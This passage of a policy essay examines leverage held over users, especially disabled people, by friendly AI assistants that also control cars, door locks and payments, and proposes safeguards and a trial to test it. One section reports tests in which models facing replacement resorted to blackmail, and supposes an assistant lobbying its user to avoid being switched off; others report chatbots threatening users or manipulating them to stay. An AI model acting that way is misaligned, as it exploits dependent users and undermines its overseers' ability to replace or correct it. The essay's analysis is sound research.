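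But caution is easier for people who have other options. Among blind and low-vision participants, 47% thought developing self-driving vehicles was extremely important, compared with 12% of sighted participants. Yet only 49% of the 35 blind and low-vision people who had ridden in one said the experience was fully accessible, compared with 75% of sighted riders. People with the greatest need may use a service despite its faults because the alternatives are worse.

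The relationship and the control therefore seem most likely to reinforce each other while the control stays in the background, and least likely to do so just after a refusal. The most convincing explanation is that people neglect their alternatives, because this takes only a little reluctance to look elsewhere and could continue for years without a quarrel. But the evidence is too indirect to support more than a tentative view.

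### Who could use the leverage

The company that provides an AI has the most obvious power over the relationship. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, points out that a relationship with an AI always involves a third party, the provider, which can decide how the AI responds, change this without the user's agreement, and end the service. In February 2023 Replika's maker, Luka, removed sexually explicit roleplay, and users found companions they had known for months "cold" and "distant". In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT much more flattering, then reversed it within days. Users could not stop either change from within the conversation.

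Lange concludes that, other things being equal, it is wrong to design a companion that invites commitment when an outside company can rewrite it in this way. The examples are weaker evidence that companies want to exploit users, since Luka took away a feature people valued and OpenAI called its own update too sycophantic. The manipulative replies to users' goodbyes are better evidence, because they kept people on the app after they had tried to leave.

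A company could also increase its leverage without anyone choosing to. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, judgements or actions. Training an assistant on such ratings could make it encourage people to defer to it. Manzini and colleagues warn that users can become emotionally dependent, and so open to manipulation, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

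Attachment also gives users some power over the provider. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), an analysis of reactions to GPT-4o's replacement, argues that emotional bonds make it harder for a provider to discontinue a model and may lead it to keep an old one running to avoid a backlash. But Ana is in a worse position to protest than a chatbot user like her neighbour. If angry customers agreed to cancel for a month, her neighbour would lose some companionship by joining them, while Ana would have to find another way to the hospital.

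A member of the household may have more reason than the company to control someone. In the BMW and Tesla cases, former partners used car apps to harass women. Pickering's *When technology hurts* describes interviews with 15 women with physical disabilities who had used the domestic abuse charity Refuge. One, whom Pickering calls Kate, lived with cameras in every room and smart devices that her partner had set up, and she had no access to the apps. He told her the cameras were for her benefit. Another woman's partner hid her screen reader, the software that reads text aloud, to make her rely on him more.

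These interviews show that some people are able and inclined to use their control over things a disabled partner needs. They do not show how common this is, because all the women had sought help. The partners also did not need a friendly AI to do this. If they had controlled an assistant like Ana's, its conversations might have given them more information, but premise 4 would be true of them even if premise 3 were false.

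Third, the AI itself could use the leverage to pursue a goal of its own. Manzini and colleagues mention reports from 2023 that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened and insulted users, often after they had deliberately provoked it. The chatbot controlled nothing those users needed, and its threats are weak evidence that it had a lasting goal.

In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies worked as assistants in fictional workplaces and learned that someone planned to replace them. Some resorted to blackmail, using private information they had found while working. The tests show that a model can recognise leverage over a person and try to use it. They are weak evidence of how often an assistant would do this in real use, because the scenarios were artificial and left the models few other ways to reach their goals.

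Ana's assistant would know many private things about her and also control her car. If it had a goal of avoiding replacement, it could tell her that it was afraid of being switched off and ask her to complain to the company. If she both liked the assistant and needed it, she would have two reasons to agree, so it might not need to threaten her. This is speculative, and companions that express needs today may do so only because their makers designed or trained them that way.

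Premise 4 is therefore well supported for some abusive partners and former partners, plausible for companies, and least certain for the AI itself. It has to be true of only one of these for the argument to work, but users need different protections against each. For example, a company's promise not to raise prices would not protect someone whose son holds the password.

### The objection that these systems free people

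A strict limit could harm people like Brenda and Brian Marquis of Durham, New Hampshire. O'Brien (2026) reports in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* that Brian has dementia and has lived with a brain injury since a car crash in 2012. Brenda, who looks after him, uses a motorised wheelchair. They couldn't find enough human help at home, so Brenda wrote to Momotaz Begum, a robotics professor at the nearby University of New Hampshire.

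The couple now have a Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that sells for nearly $30,000, and they call it Robbie. It reminds Brian to eat, drink and take his medicine, and prompts him to wash after he enters the bathroom. He says the robot "just really kind of set me free almost". Brenda used to order groceries because she was afraid to leave him alone for long. Now she can go to the shop or to a game of mahjong.

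The robot has made the couple more dependent in the need-based sense, because if it stopped working, Brenda would lose outings that she did not have before. But she would be no worse off than she was without it, provided she had not given up other help in the meantime. It would be a mistake to count this kind of dependence as harm. One couple's experience in a university project can't show how most households would fare, but it shows that people can become more dependent and freer at the same time.

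The robot also differs from Ana's assistant. Brian can say no when it asks whether he wants to exercise, and nothing in O'Brien's account suggests that it can lock a door or withhold money. The couple's experience therefore supports helpful robots more than it supports giving one assistant control over everything.

Robotaxis are a closer comparison because they control a journey. In a letter to the US Senate, the American Council of the Blind (2026) says that most blind people cannot drive and are "completely dependent on other drivers or public transportation". Claire Stanley, the group's director of advocacy, wrote that drivers constantly refuse her guide dog, although the law requires them to take it. In April 2025 she took a Waymo in Phoenix and travelled in a car by herself for the first time.

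Human drivers already control whether Stanley gets a ride, and some misuse that control. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people*, quotes another guide-dog user, Olivia Norman, who says about half of Uber and Lyft drivers refuse her. If each driver decided independently, the chance of three refusals in a row would be one in eight. A robotaxi company may refuse her far less often, but if it suspended her account, she would lose access to all its cars at once. Exchanging frequent small refusals for a rare but much more serious one is probably good for her as long as human drivers are still available.

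Wheelchair users in Washington, DC told Kagan-Kans that their transport had worsened over the past decade. The city required some traditional taxis to be accessible but did not extend this rule to Uber and Lyft, and accessible taxi service declined after those companies arrived. Current robotaxis exclude many of the same people. Of the 159 people with physical disabilities in Heydarian and colleagues' survey, only nine had ridden in a self-driving vehicle. Among all participants, 98% rated public transport at least somewhat important, compared with 47% for the development of self-driving vehicles.

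Disability-rights activists have long argued that independence means controlling the help you receive, not doing without help. On this view, a woman who decides when her carer comes and what the carer does is more independent than one who struggles to dress alone because she has been taught that asking for help is weakness. By the same reasoning, a car makes someone more independent if they can call it whenever they like, even if they would miss it badly, but not if it comes only when they keep the company happy.

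This matches the preferences of blind and low-vision people interviewed for *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025). They saw owning a self-driving car as the most desirable way to become independent, although they recognised that a shared service would be cheaper. Ownership would give them more control over the help they get from the car, but a maker that could disable it remotely would still have some control over them.

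The objection therefore refutes any version of the argument that treats dependence itself as the harm, and it is a strong reason not to keep these systems from people who need them. But it is not a reason to reject limits that give users more control, and it does not show that the assistant has to be friendly. Anna Zivarts, a low-vision writer whom Kagan-Kans quotes, valued her first robotaxi ride partly because she did not have to explain to another person where she was going, so a talkative assistant might have spoiled it for her.

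### Comparison with a human carer

Ana's neighbour may be the wrong comparison for some users. Without an AI assistant, they might depend on a human carer who also combines friendship with control over necessities. Saxton, Curry and colleagues (2001), in *Bring My Scooter So I Can Leave You*, interviewed 72 women with physical and cognitive disabilities about abuse by people who provided personal assistance. They conclude that a carer can commit abuse by withdrawing or restricting access to equipment, medication or money. One of the main themes was confusion over personal boundaries. Using friends and relatives as carers also caused complications.

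An AI assistant that can fetch a person's scooter or order her medication could make her less dependent on a carer who refuses to do these things, because it gives her a second source of help. If it replaced all her human carers, she would again depend on a single source.

A human carer gives a client some protections that an AI assistant does not. Lange notes that an employer can shape how a person behaves at work but cannot rewrite her personality. A carer told to frighten a client into paying more could refuse, or warn the client's family. She can also feel a client's reproach, while Manzini and colleagues point out that a user's disappointment or anger cannot hurt an AI that has no feelings. But an assistant doesn't get tired or lose its temper, and it can keep a complete record of what it did.

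### A friend and a machine with the only key

Two thought experiments help separate friendship from control. In the first, Ana's friend Leah lives next door and holds the only key to Ana's house. Leah lets her in every evening, and they usually talk for a while. In the second, a silent machine by the door holds the only key and lets Ana in when she presses a button.

Suppose one winter night each of them will open the door only if Ana pays $50. She is cold and has nowhere else to go, so she would probably pay either of them. Leah's demand would hurt more and might end the friendship, but Ana's need to get indoors is the same in both cases.

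The two cases differ more in the months before. If a machine had held the only key, Ana would have had a second one cut in the first week. With Leah holding it, she might have put this off, because asking to copy it could look like distrust. The friendship therefore made Ana less likely to protect herself, but it also made protection less necessary, since Leah cares about her and would be ashamed to leave her outside.

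If the machine has a friendly voice and Ana feels awkward about copying the key, she has the same reluctance she had with Leah, but the machine lacks the loyalty that made it reasonable to trust Leah. Whether people would feel awkward in front of a machine is an empirical question. The thought experiments suggest looking at whether people arrange another way in beforehand, since friendliness may add little to the machine's hold on the night itself.

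### An experiment to test the third premise

A trial could randomly assign 1,600 people to four equal groups for eight weeks. Everyone would talk to an assistant for ten minutes a day and receive a travel credit of $10 a week. The assistant would be friendly in two groups and neutral in the other two. In one friendly group and one neutral group, the assistant would release the credit and could delay it. In the other two groups, a separate app would pay the credit automatically.

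The people whose assistant controlled the credit could arrange the equivalent of a spare key. If they spent some time registering during the first four weeks, the separate app would pay them for the rest of the trial even if they gave up the assistant. Registration would then close, because people have to arrange a real spare key before they need it.

After four weeks, the researchers would ask each person to name the smallest payment they would accept to give up the assistant for the remaining four. A computer would pick an offer at random, and anyone who had asked for that amount or less would receive the full offer and lose the assistant. People would have no reason to exaggerate, because asking for too much could make them miss an offer they would have accepted.

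Reinforcement would be the extra amount that friendliness adds to the price when the assistant controls the credit, compared with when it doesn't. The table gives three possible results, with invented average prices. In each, half of the people whose neutral assistant controls the credit have registered. The other half would lose $40 of credit, which adds $20 to the group's average price.

| Result | Neutral, no control | Friendly, no control | Neutral, control | Friendly, control | Reinforcement |
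|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ties add up | $5 | $15 | $25 | $35 | $0 |
| Friendliness discourages registration | $5 | $15 | $25 | $45 | $10 |
| Control spoils the friendliness | $5 | $15 | $25 | $27 | −$8 |

In the second row, only a quarter of the people with a friendly assistant that controls the credit have registered. The other three-quarters would lose the $40, which adds $30 to the average price instead of $20. That extra $10 accounts for all the reinforcement. This result would be the clearest evidence for premise 3, because it would show how the effect came about as well as its size. Reinforcement near zero would count against the premise, and a negative figure would suggest that people resent control more when it comes from a friendly assistant.

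The trial needs many participants because it compares two differences. If individual prices typically differed from the average by about $30, 400 people in each group would give an estimate of reinforcement accurate to within about $6. With 100 in each group, the margin of error would be about $12, too wide to distinguish the second row from the first.

The researchers could also delay the credit by a day in the third week for a randomly chosen half of each group. The assistant would announce the delay in groups where it had control, and the app would announce it in the others. If a single delay turned people against a friendly assistant, reinforcement should be lower among people who had the delay than among those who did not.

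Giving every participant the same conversation time would rule out one possible cause of reinforcement, that people who need an assistant spend more hours with it. If reinforcement appeared only in a second trial, where people could talk as much as they liked, the extra hours would be the likely reason. Neither trial would show whether a company could use private disclosures to time its demands, which would be hard to test ethically.

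A travel credit also matters much less than access to one's home. People might not bother to protect $40 but take great care over getting into their homes, and the trial would then overstate reinforcement for someone like Ana. It could equally understate reinforcement, because no participant would spend months relying on the assistant to get home at night. A positive result would therefore justify a longer trial among people who already use such assistants, with human helpline staff who could always release the ride or open the door.

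## Limits that deployers can set

Nobody has yet tested in a trial whether an assistant's friendliness and control strengthen each other, but a company selling an assistant like Ana's has to set its rules now. Several limits would protect her either way, because they act on separate parts of the $280 a month of leverage: $200 of practical loss, $50 of switching costs and $30 of attachment. Others would matter mainly if friendliness and control do strengthen each other.

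### Separating the conversation from the car

Ana confides in the same system that controls whether her car comes. A company could separate these two jobs so that the friendly assistant cannot refuse her a ride. Waymo separates them in its Ojai van, where Google's Gemini can request that the van pull over, but separate software, the Waymo Driver, controls the journey. According to Waymo, Gemini also has no access to real-time driving data.

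In December 2025 a researcher found draft instructions for a Gemini assistant, more than 1,200 lines long, in the code of Waymo's app. According to Wong's *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*, the draft required Gemini to be a friendly companion but never speak as though it were the driver. If a passenger asked how it saw the road, it had to refer to the Waymo Driver's sensors, not its own. It also had to decline requests to change the speed or route, make purchases or discuss the passenger's account.

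Besides instructions, the draft gave Gemini a short list of functions, such as changing the temperature, skipping a song and calling human support. None of them could alter the route or lock a door. This limit is a stronger protection than an instruction, because a passenger might get a language model to ignore an instruction but can't make it use a function it doesn't have. Passengers got out by pulling the inside door handle twice, so leaving the car did not depend on the conversation.

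A Waymo spokesperson said at the time that some of these features might never reach passengers, and the released version differs from the draft. The draft directed passengers to an on-screen button if they wanted to stop, but they can now ask Gemini aloud.

This kind of separation would prevent the assistant from refusing Ana a car because of something she said. If the company also kept her conversations out of its booking and pricing systems, it could not time a price rise for the day of her scan. Separation mainly guards against reinforcement, though. The $280 would hardly change, because she would still need the car and still like the assistant.

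Separating the assistant from the system that controls rides also has limits, as Waymo's design shows. Alphabet owns both Waymo and Google, so the two systems still serve one parent company. The draft instructed Gemini to answer questions about accidents with a general assurance that Waymo's cars are safe, so the assistant can promote Waymo even though it can't withhold a ride.

Amazon has merged the roles in Alexa+, which is more convenient. Under Waymo's draft, a passenger who asked Gemini for a different drop-off point had to make the change in the app, which could be hard for someone with poor sight or shaky hands. A merged assistant can keep some of the protection if its refusals follow a fixed rule, such as Alexa's PIN check.

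### A fallback that works without the company

A good fallback reduces Ana's practical loss, which is the largest part of the leverage over her. Suppose the company gave her a physical key and paid a taxi firm to be on call at night. If this raised the value of her best alternative from $400 to $500 a month, her practical loss would fall from $200 to $100 and the leverage from $280 to $180.

The fallback has to keep working when the main service stops, whatever the cause. The taxi booking must not depend on the same account. The lock needs to work locally, because a keypad that checks each code with the company's server will fail when the server does. Ring's planned lock gives its owner several ways in, though some failures could affect more than one of them.

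Providing a human helpline costs more than providing a physical key. A company needs about five staff to keep one person answering at all hours. If each costs $60,000 a year, the helpline costs $300,000 a year, which is $2.50 a month per user for a company with 10,000 users but $50 for a company with 500. Requiring every company to run its own helpline could therefore drive out small firms and leave users with fewer suppliers. A rule that let small firms share a helpline could avoid this.

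A key has risks too, because Ana could lose it or a relative who wanted to control her could take it. A fallback also has to suit the person. Someone who can't turn a key may need a large button, or a neighbour with permission to open the door.

### Plain wording when money or access is at stake

The company could leave the assistant as warm as Ana likes in the evenings but require plain wording when she cancels or pays, and when it offers her an upgrade or refuses her something. If she cancelled, the assistant would tell her when the service ends, how to get her data and how to book a taxi, without saying that it would miss her. She would be just as attached to it, but the company could not use her attachment to influence her decision.

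A ban that covered only guilt and sadness would be too narrow. In the experiments on goodbyes, the reply that kept people longest only hinted that the chatbot had something more to say. A fixed text for each of the four moments would also exclude hints, and an outside auditor could check it. The text could still include practical questions, such as whether Ana has another way home tonight.

This costs a company little except the sales made through emotional pressure. Some users might find the sudden change of tone cold, particularly if they had just been talking about something painful. Showing the text on a screen, or reading it in a different voice, would make clear that it comes from the company.

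A few companies and governments have moved in this direction. The draft for Waymo's Gemini had it simply agree to be quiet when asked to stop talking. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that since 15 July 2026, Chinese providers have had to stop promptly when a user asks to exit, including by voice, and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation.

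From January 2027, Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* will require operators to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, these include asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". This protection covers only minors, so a company could still ask Ana, who is an adult, to upgrade for the sake of the friendship.

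### The same car for people who don't talk

If talkative passengers got their cars sooner, Ana would have a reason to chat when she would rather be quiet. Her attachment might then grow, and she would tell the company more about herself. A company can prevent this by giving silent users the same price, waiting time and quality of service as talkative ones. This limit, like separation, mainly prevents reinforcement.

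An auditor could test compliance with the rule by comparing waits on similar trips. If silent passengers waited 14 minutes on average and talkative ones waited nine, the company would have broken the rule. This could happen without anyone intending it, since a system trained to increase conversation time could produce such a gap on its own.

The company would still need Ana's destination, so the limit would apply only to information the service doesn't need, such as why she is going to hospital or how she feels about it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent to the use of personal data may not count as freely given if a company makes its service conditional on data it doesn't need. This rule partly limits required disclosure, but it doesn't stop a company from rewarding small talk.

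According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 243, the state's law on companion chatbots, would have required operators to take steps to keep chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. The enacted law contains neither requirement.

The main drawback is that people who would gladly listen to the assistant in exchange for a lower fare lose that option. A company might offer Ana $3 off each ride if the assistant could talk to her about local shops. But that is hard to distinguish from charging her $3 extra for a quiet ride, and the poorest passengers would find the discount hardest to refuse. Waymo avoids the problem in the Ojai by keeping Gemini inactive until a passenger presses its icon.

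### Suspensions, data and closures

One suspension can cut off services that had nothing to do with the complaint, as Brandon Jackson found when Amazon locked his account. If a passenger who shared a ride with Ana accused her of being abusive, the company could pause her shared rides, tell her why the same day and let her appeal to a person who must answer within two days. Her front door and bill payments would keep working. This would limit how much she could lose through a single decision, though it would not change how good her alternatives are.

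There have to be exceptions. If a thief is using Ana's account, the company should block remote unlocking at once and explain afterwards, but her physical key and keypad code should keep working. If she doesn't pay for her rides, the company can stop providing them, but it doesn't need to lock her out of her house to collect the debt.

The EU's Digital Services Act entitles people to an explanation and an appeal when a platform suspends them over content they posted. Chinese providers of human-like AI must run a complaints process with set deadlines. Neither rule prevents a company from cutting off a person's home access because of a dispute about a car.

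Data export reduces switching costs, though perhaps less than one might expect. In the earlier example, a file that any rival could read would save Ana the $240 she would otherwise spend re-teaching her routines. Spread over a year, that saving would reduce the leverage by $20 a month, from $280 to $260. She would still have to spend $360 to replace linked devices.

The file would also be sensitive because it would show when Ana is at the hospital and, if it included her carers' door codes, how to get into her home. The company could leave out the codes and have her create new ones when she moves.

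Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let people in the EU obtain the data that their connected products generate and have it sent to another company. The rule also covers virtual assistants to the extent that they interact with such a product. Ana could therefore ask for the record of her requests to the lock, but not necessarily for what the company had inferred from her evening conversations. The Act's separate rules on switching suppliers apply to cloud computing and similar services. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes both the Data Act and the EU's AI Act as narrow by design.

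China goes further on conversations by requiring providers to let users copy and delete their chat history. Providers must also give notice before closing a service or, if that is impossible, announce the closure promptly. The rules don't say how long the notice must be, and a few days was too short for families who owned the robot Moxie. A company that controls someone's front door could promise 90 days' notice, set aside enough money to run its servers for that long, and release software for local operation before it gets into difficulty. The reserve would leave less of investors' money to spend on the product, which may be why start-ups rarely volunteer to do this.

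### Spending limits and a night to think

Suppose the deployer lets the assistant spend up to $100 a week of Ana's money, and no new contract or higher subscription takes effect until she confirms it the next morning. The five-year contract it pressed on her during the ride home from hospital would then not bind her that night. By morning she would be at home, and a threat to leave her stranded would put much less pressure on her.

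The delay does not make her less dependent. If the company announced a price rise of $100 a month, she could think about it for a week and still be better off paying. Spending limits protect her from pressure at a bad moment, but she would need better alternatives to avoid paying a high price.

A badly designed cap could also do harm. If Ana had used up her $100 and needed a ride home at midnight, the cap would strand her, so journeys home and emergencies need an exemption. Extra confirmations are tiring for people who find phones difficult, although a spoken PIN would be enough for most payments.

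Waymo's draft was the strictest and had Gemini refuse to handle money at all. China requires providers to let parents restrict what their children spend. It also requires providers to step in when a user of any age is suffering a serious financial loss, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the rules. That would help someone losing her savings to a fraudster, but probably not someone whose own assistant was overcharging her by $20 a month.

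### Removing another person's access

The limits so far mostly restrain the company, but the person using the leverage may be a relative or former partner. The driver whose former husband could open her BMW's windows needed a quick way to remove him from the account. In 2024, sponsors of a proposed California law on this told a state Senate committee that carmakers were "routinely" denying such requests, according to The Markup's *Car tracking can enable domestic abuse* (2024).

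California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1394* (2024) has required carmakers since July 2025 to remove another person's remote access to a vehicle within two business days of a driver's complete request. The driver must give the vehicle's identification number and proof of legal possession, such as a title or a court order, but doesn't have to prove abuse. The carmaker may not charge a fee or ask the account holder for permission.

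Two business days can span a weekend, so someone who applies on a Friday might wait until Tuesday while the other person can still see where the car is. The law therefore also requires a control inside the car that turns off location tracking immediately, without a password and without alerting the account holder. Only someone in the car can turn tracking back on. This requirement took effect in July 2026 for existing cars that can receive the necessary software, and applies to new cars from 2028. A car thief could presumably use the same control, a risk the legislature accepted.

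IAPP's *New state laws protect abuse survivors from misuse of vehicle connectivity* compares California's law with a similar one in New York. New York also sets a deadline of two business days but requires a written statement that the applicant is a victim of domestic violence. Carmakers face penalties of up to $500 per violation.

California extended the idea to the home in January 2026. Local News Matters reports that the new law covers smart locks, home cameras and online accounts. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025) gives the company two business days to either remove the abuser's access or explain how the survivor can reset the device. Anyone beside the device must be able to reset it without a password. The company can't use debt on the account as a reason to refuse. Unlike the law on cars, this one requires evidence of abuse, such as a police report or a signed statement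 from a doctor or social worker.

Requiring proof protects people from false requests. Without it, an abuser could use the same procedure to lock out the victim. The EFF, a digital rights group, supported the bill on cars partly because its wording did not seem to give abusers new ways to stalk or harass people.

Suppose Ana lives in California and her son, who set up the assistant, is using it to watch her. The law on cars would not help her, because she is a passenger without legal possession of the car. The law on homes could help with the lock, if she had the evidence, but it exempts any company that is subject to the law on cars. Read literally, this exemption would free a carmaker that also sold door locks from the rules for locks, and it could also free a company that runs both Ana's car and her door. A court might interpret the exemption more narrowly.

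Without waiting for a law to require it, a deployer could let Ana see everyone who has access to her account, remove any of them herself and keep her conversations private from whoever pays the bill. These controls would make it harder for some families to look after a relative. A daughter who cares for a father with dementia may have good reason to know where his car is, and he might remove her by mistake. The deployer could let him choose a trusted person in advance to confirm such changes.

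### A day without the system

A company could test for dependence by asking volunteers to manage without the assistant for a day, since heavy use and satisfaction are poor guides to dependence. A volunteer, Ana, would list ten things she needs to do, such as getting to an appointment, entering her house and paying for food, and a helpline could restore the service at once. If she managed eight of them but could not get home at night or open her door, the company would know which fallbacks she lacked. If she repeated the test a year later and managed only five, her need-based dependence would have grown.

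Shutting the service off for a day would reveal little about how hard it is to switch or how attached users are, and it could be dangerous for someone who relies on the system for medicine. It would be safer to measure the share of users who have a second working way to get home and a second way to get inside. The company can do this by asking users to try each alternative while the main service is still running. It could then compare users of friendly assistants with users of neutral ones, ideally after assigning them at random. If users of friendly assistants had fewer working alternatives, this would be evidence for the main way attachment might strengthen control.

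These results would be valuable to anyone setting prices because they show which customers can't leave. An independent body should therefore hold them, or the company should keep only totals.

Companies have started to measure emotional dependence on chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. China requires providers to assess safety before launch, and the assessment must cover how long people use the service. Neither approach would show whether a person could get into their house without their AI assistant.

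### What laws and developers' rules require

Most laws on companion AI regulate what an assistant says to people, regardless of what it controls. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes Ana's assistant. The law exempts voice-controlled speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. Most of its duties concern suicide prevention, minors and telling users that they are talking to an AI. A company could comply with all its duties and still refuse to open Ana's door until she paid more.

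Small differences in wording could determine whether a system like Alexa+ counts as a companion chatbot. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) examines California's law alongside similar laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect in January 2027. Oregon exempts stand-alone voice assistants whether or not they form relationships. The same friendly smart speaker could therefore be a companion chatbot in Washington but not in Oregon.

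Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California added time limits for minors, mandatory safety plans and alerts to parents in September 2026. OpenAI supported the measure. The limits on chatbot use again apply to minors, not to adults such as Ana.

China's rules come closest to protecting adults from a friendly assistant that exploits them. They bar services that offer continuing emotional interaction from inducing emotional dependence by pandering excessively to users, and from using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. The fines are small, at most about $30,000 even when someone's life or health has suffered, but regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service.

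A businesslike assistant that controlled a door would fall outside these rules because it would offer no emotional interaction. China also issued separate standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI in 2026. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes them as addressing physical safety and liability.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to decide and are likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a harmful way. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. If a cheerful suggestion costs Ana $20 a month, that loss would probably not count as significant harm. The five-year contract at double the price might, especially if she can't drive because of a disability.

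The EU may soon go further. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act with nearly twenty new duties (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. The act would ban "dark patterns", designs that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*, 2026), and add an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It deals with AI agents that act for consumers, but Sibony, Esposito and colleagues leave open how well it would protect people who use them (*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026).

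In the United States, responsibility for a machine that is both a product and a companion is split between agencies. Steinberg (2025) argues in *AI Is Moving Into Physical Products, And Out of Regulatory Reach* that the product safety regulator looks for physical hazards such as sharp edges, while the Federal Trade Commission can punish unfair practices but doesn't set standards for how an AI should behave.

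AI developers have published their own rules on reliance. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, Claude should not encourage reliance that a person would reject on reflection. It should also help people who lean on it emotionally find other support, and tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has discouraged replies that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant.

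These rules could make Ana's conversations healthier, but they govern only the model's behaviour. The company that builds a service around the model decides who holds the keys, what happens to a suspended account and how much notice users get before a closure.

The table compares the nine limits with the closest rules.

| Limit | What it mainly reduces | Closest rule | Does it protect an adult like Ana? |
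|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the assistant from access | Reinforcement | None | No |
| Guarantee a fallback | Practical loss | California's device reset for abuse survivors | Only in cases of abuse |
| Use plain wording at key moments | Exploitation of attachment | China's and the EU's bans on manipulation | Partly |
| Keep access independent of talking | Reinforcement | The EU's rule on consent to data use | Partly; it covers disclosure |
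| Keep suspensions narrow | Loss from a single decision | China's complaints process | No; it doesn't limit their scope |
| Offer data export and a wind-down plan | Switching costs | The EU's Data Act; China's rules on chat history and closures | Partly |
| Cap spending and delay contracts | Pressure at bad moments | China's duty to step in over serious losses | Only in extreme cases |
| Remove another person's access | A relative's or partner's leverage | California's and New York's laws | Partly; a hired car is not covered |
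| Measure dependence | Nothing directly | China's safety assessments | No; they don't test alternatives |

None of these rules requires a company to keep conversation separate from access, limit a suspension to one service or find out whether users can manage without its service. These measures matter more when one assistant both has a relationship with a person and controls something they need, which may be why laws written for either chatbots or machines leave them out.

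### The case against strict limits

Strict limits can be paternalistic. Ana is an adult, and if she likes an assistant that tells her it will miss her, a regulator needs a good reason to forbid it. The conversations are worth $30 a month to her, and a rule that made the assistant cold would remove that value to protect her from overpaying for it. But most of the limits above do not affect the conversations. Even China, which forbids providers from making dependence a goal of the service, encourages the use of human-like AI to keep older people company.

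One compromise is to let each person choose, so Ana could switch off the overnight delay on contracts if it annoyed her. But protection might then go mainly to people who know how to find the settings. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) similarly argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission's proposal leaves too much of the work to users. If protections were on from the start and Ana could turn them off at a calm moment, she would still have a choice but wouldn't need to foresee every problem.

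Disabled people could bear a large share of the burden of these limits. They are more likely to need one simple interface, and separate apps for the car, the door and the bank may each have their own accessibility faults. If safeguards raised the price by $15 a month, some people would give up the service and lose journeys they could not otherwise make. This is a good argument against requiring every limit for every product, but a weaker one against requiring fallbacks, because people with the fewest alternatives lose most when a system fails. Disabled users should also help to choose the limits, since a designer who can drive may not notice which ones make the service harder to use.

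Another objection is privacy. To warn a user who is becoming too dependent, as China requires, a company has to look for signs of dependence in her behaviour or conversations, which gives it more of the information that could help it exploit her. In Europe, EFF's *Digital Fairness in the EU* warns that regulators are considering measures that rely on expanded surveillance. This is a reason to prefer limits that need no monitoring, such as a spare key, a fixed cancellation text or a spending cap.

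The most serious objection to separating these controls is that one integrated system can be safer. Suppose Ana says in the car that she has chest pain. An assistant that controlled the route and her front door could take her straight to hospital and unlock the door for someone fetching her medicine. A strictly separated assistant could only tell her which button to press, and she might be unable to press it.

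A one-way rule would keep much of this benefit. The conversation could trigger actions that help Ana, such as calling a person or asking the car to stop, but it could never make the system refuse her a ride or keep a door shut. Waymo's pullover request already works roughly like this. Opening a front door needs more care because a stranger could imitate Ana's voice and claim to be ill, so the assistant could instead call a human operator who can unlock it.
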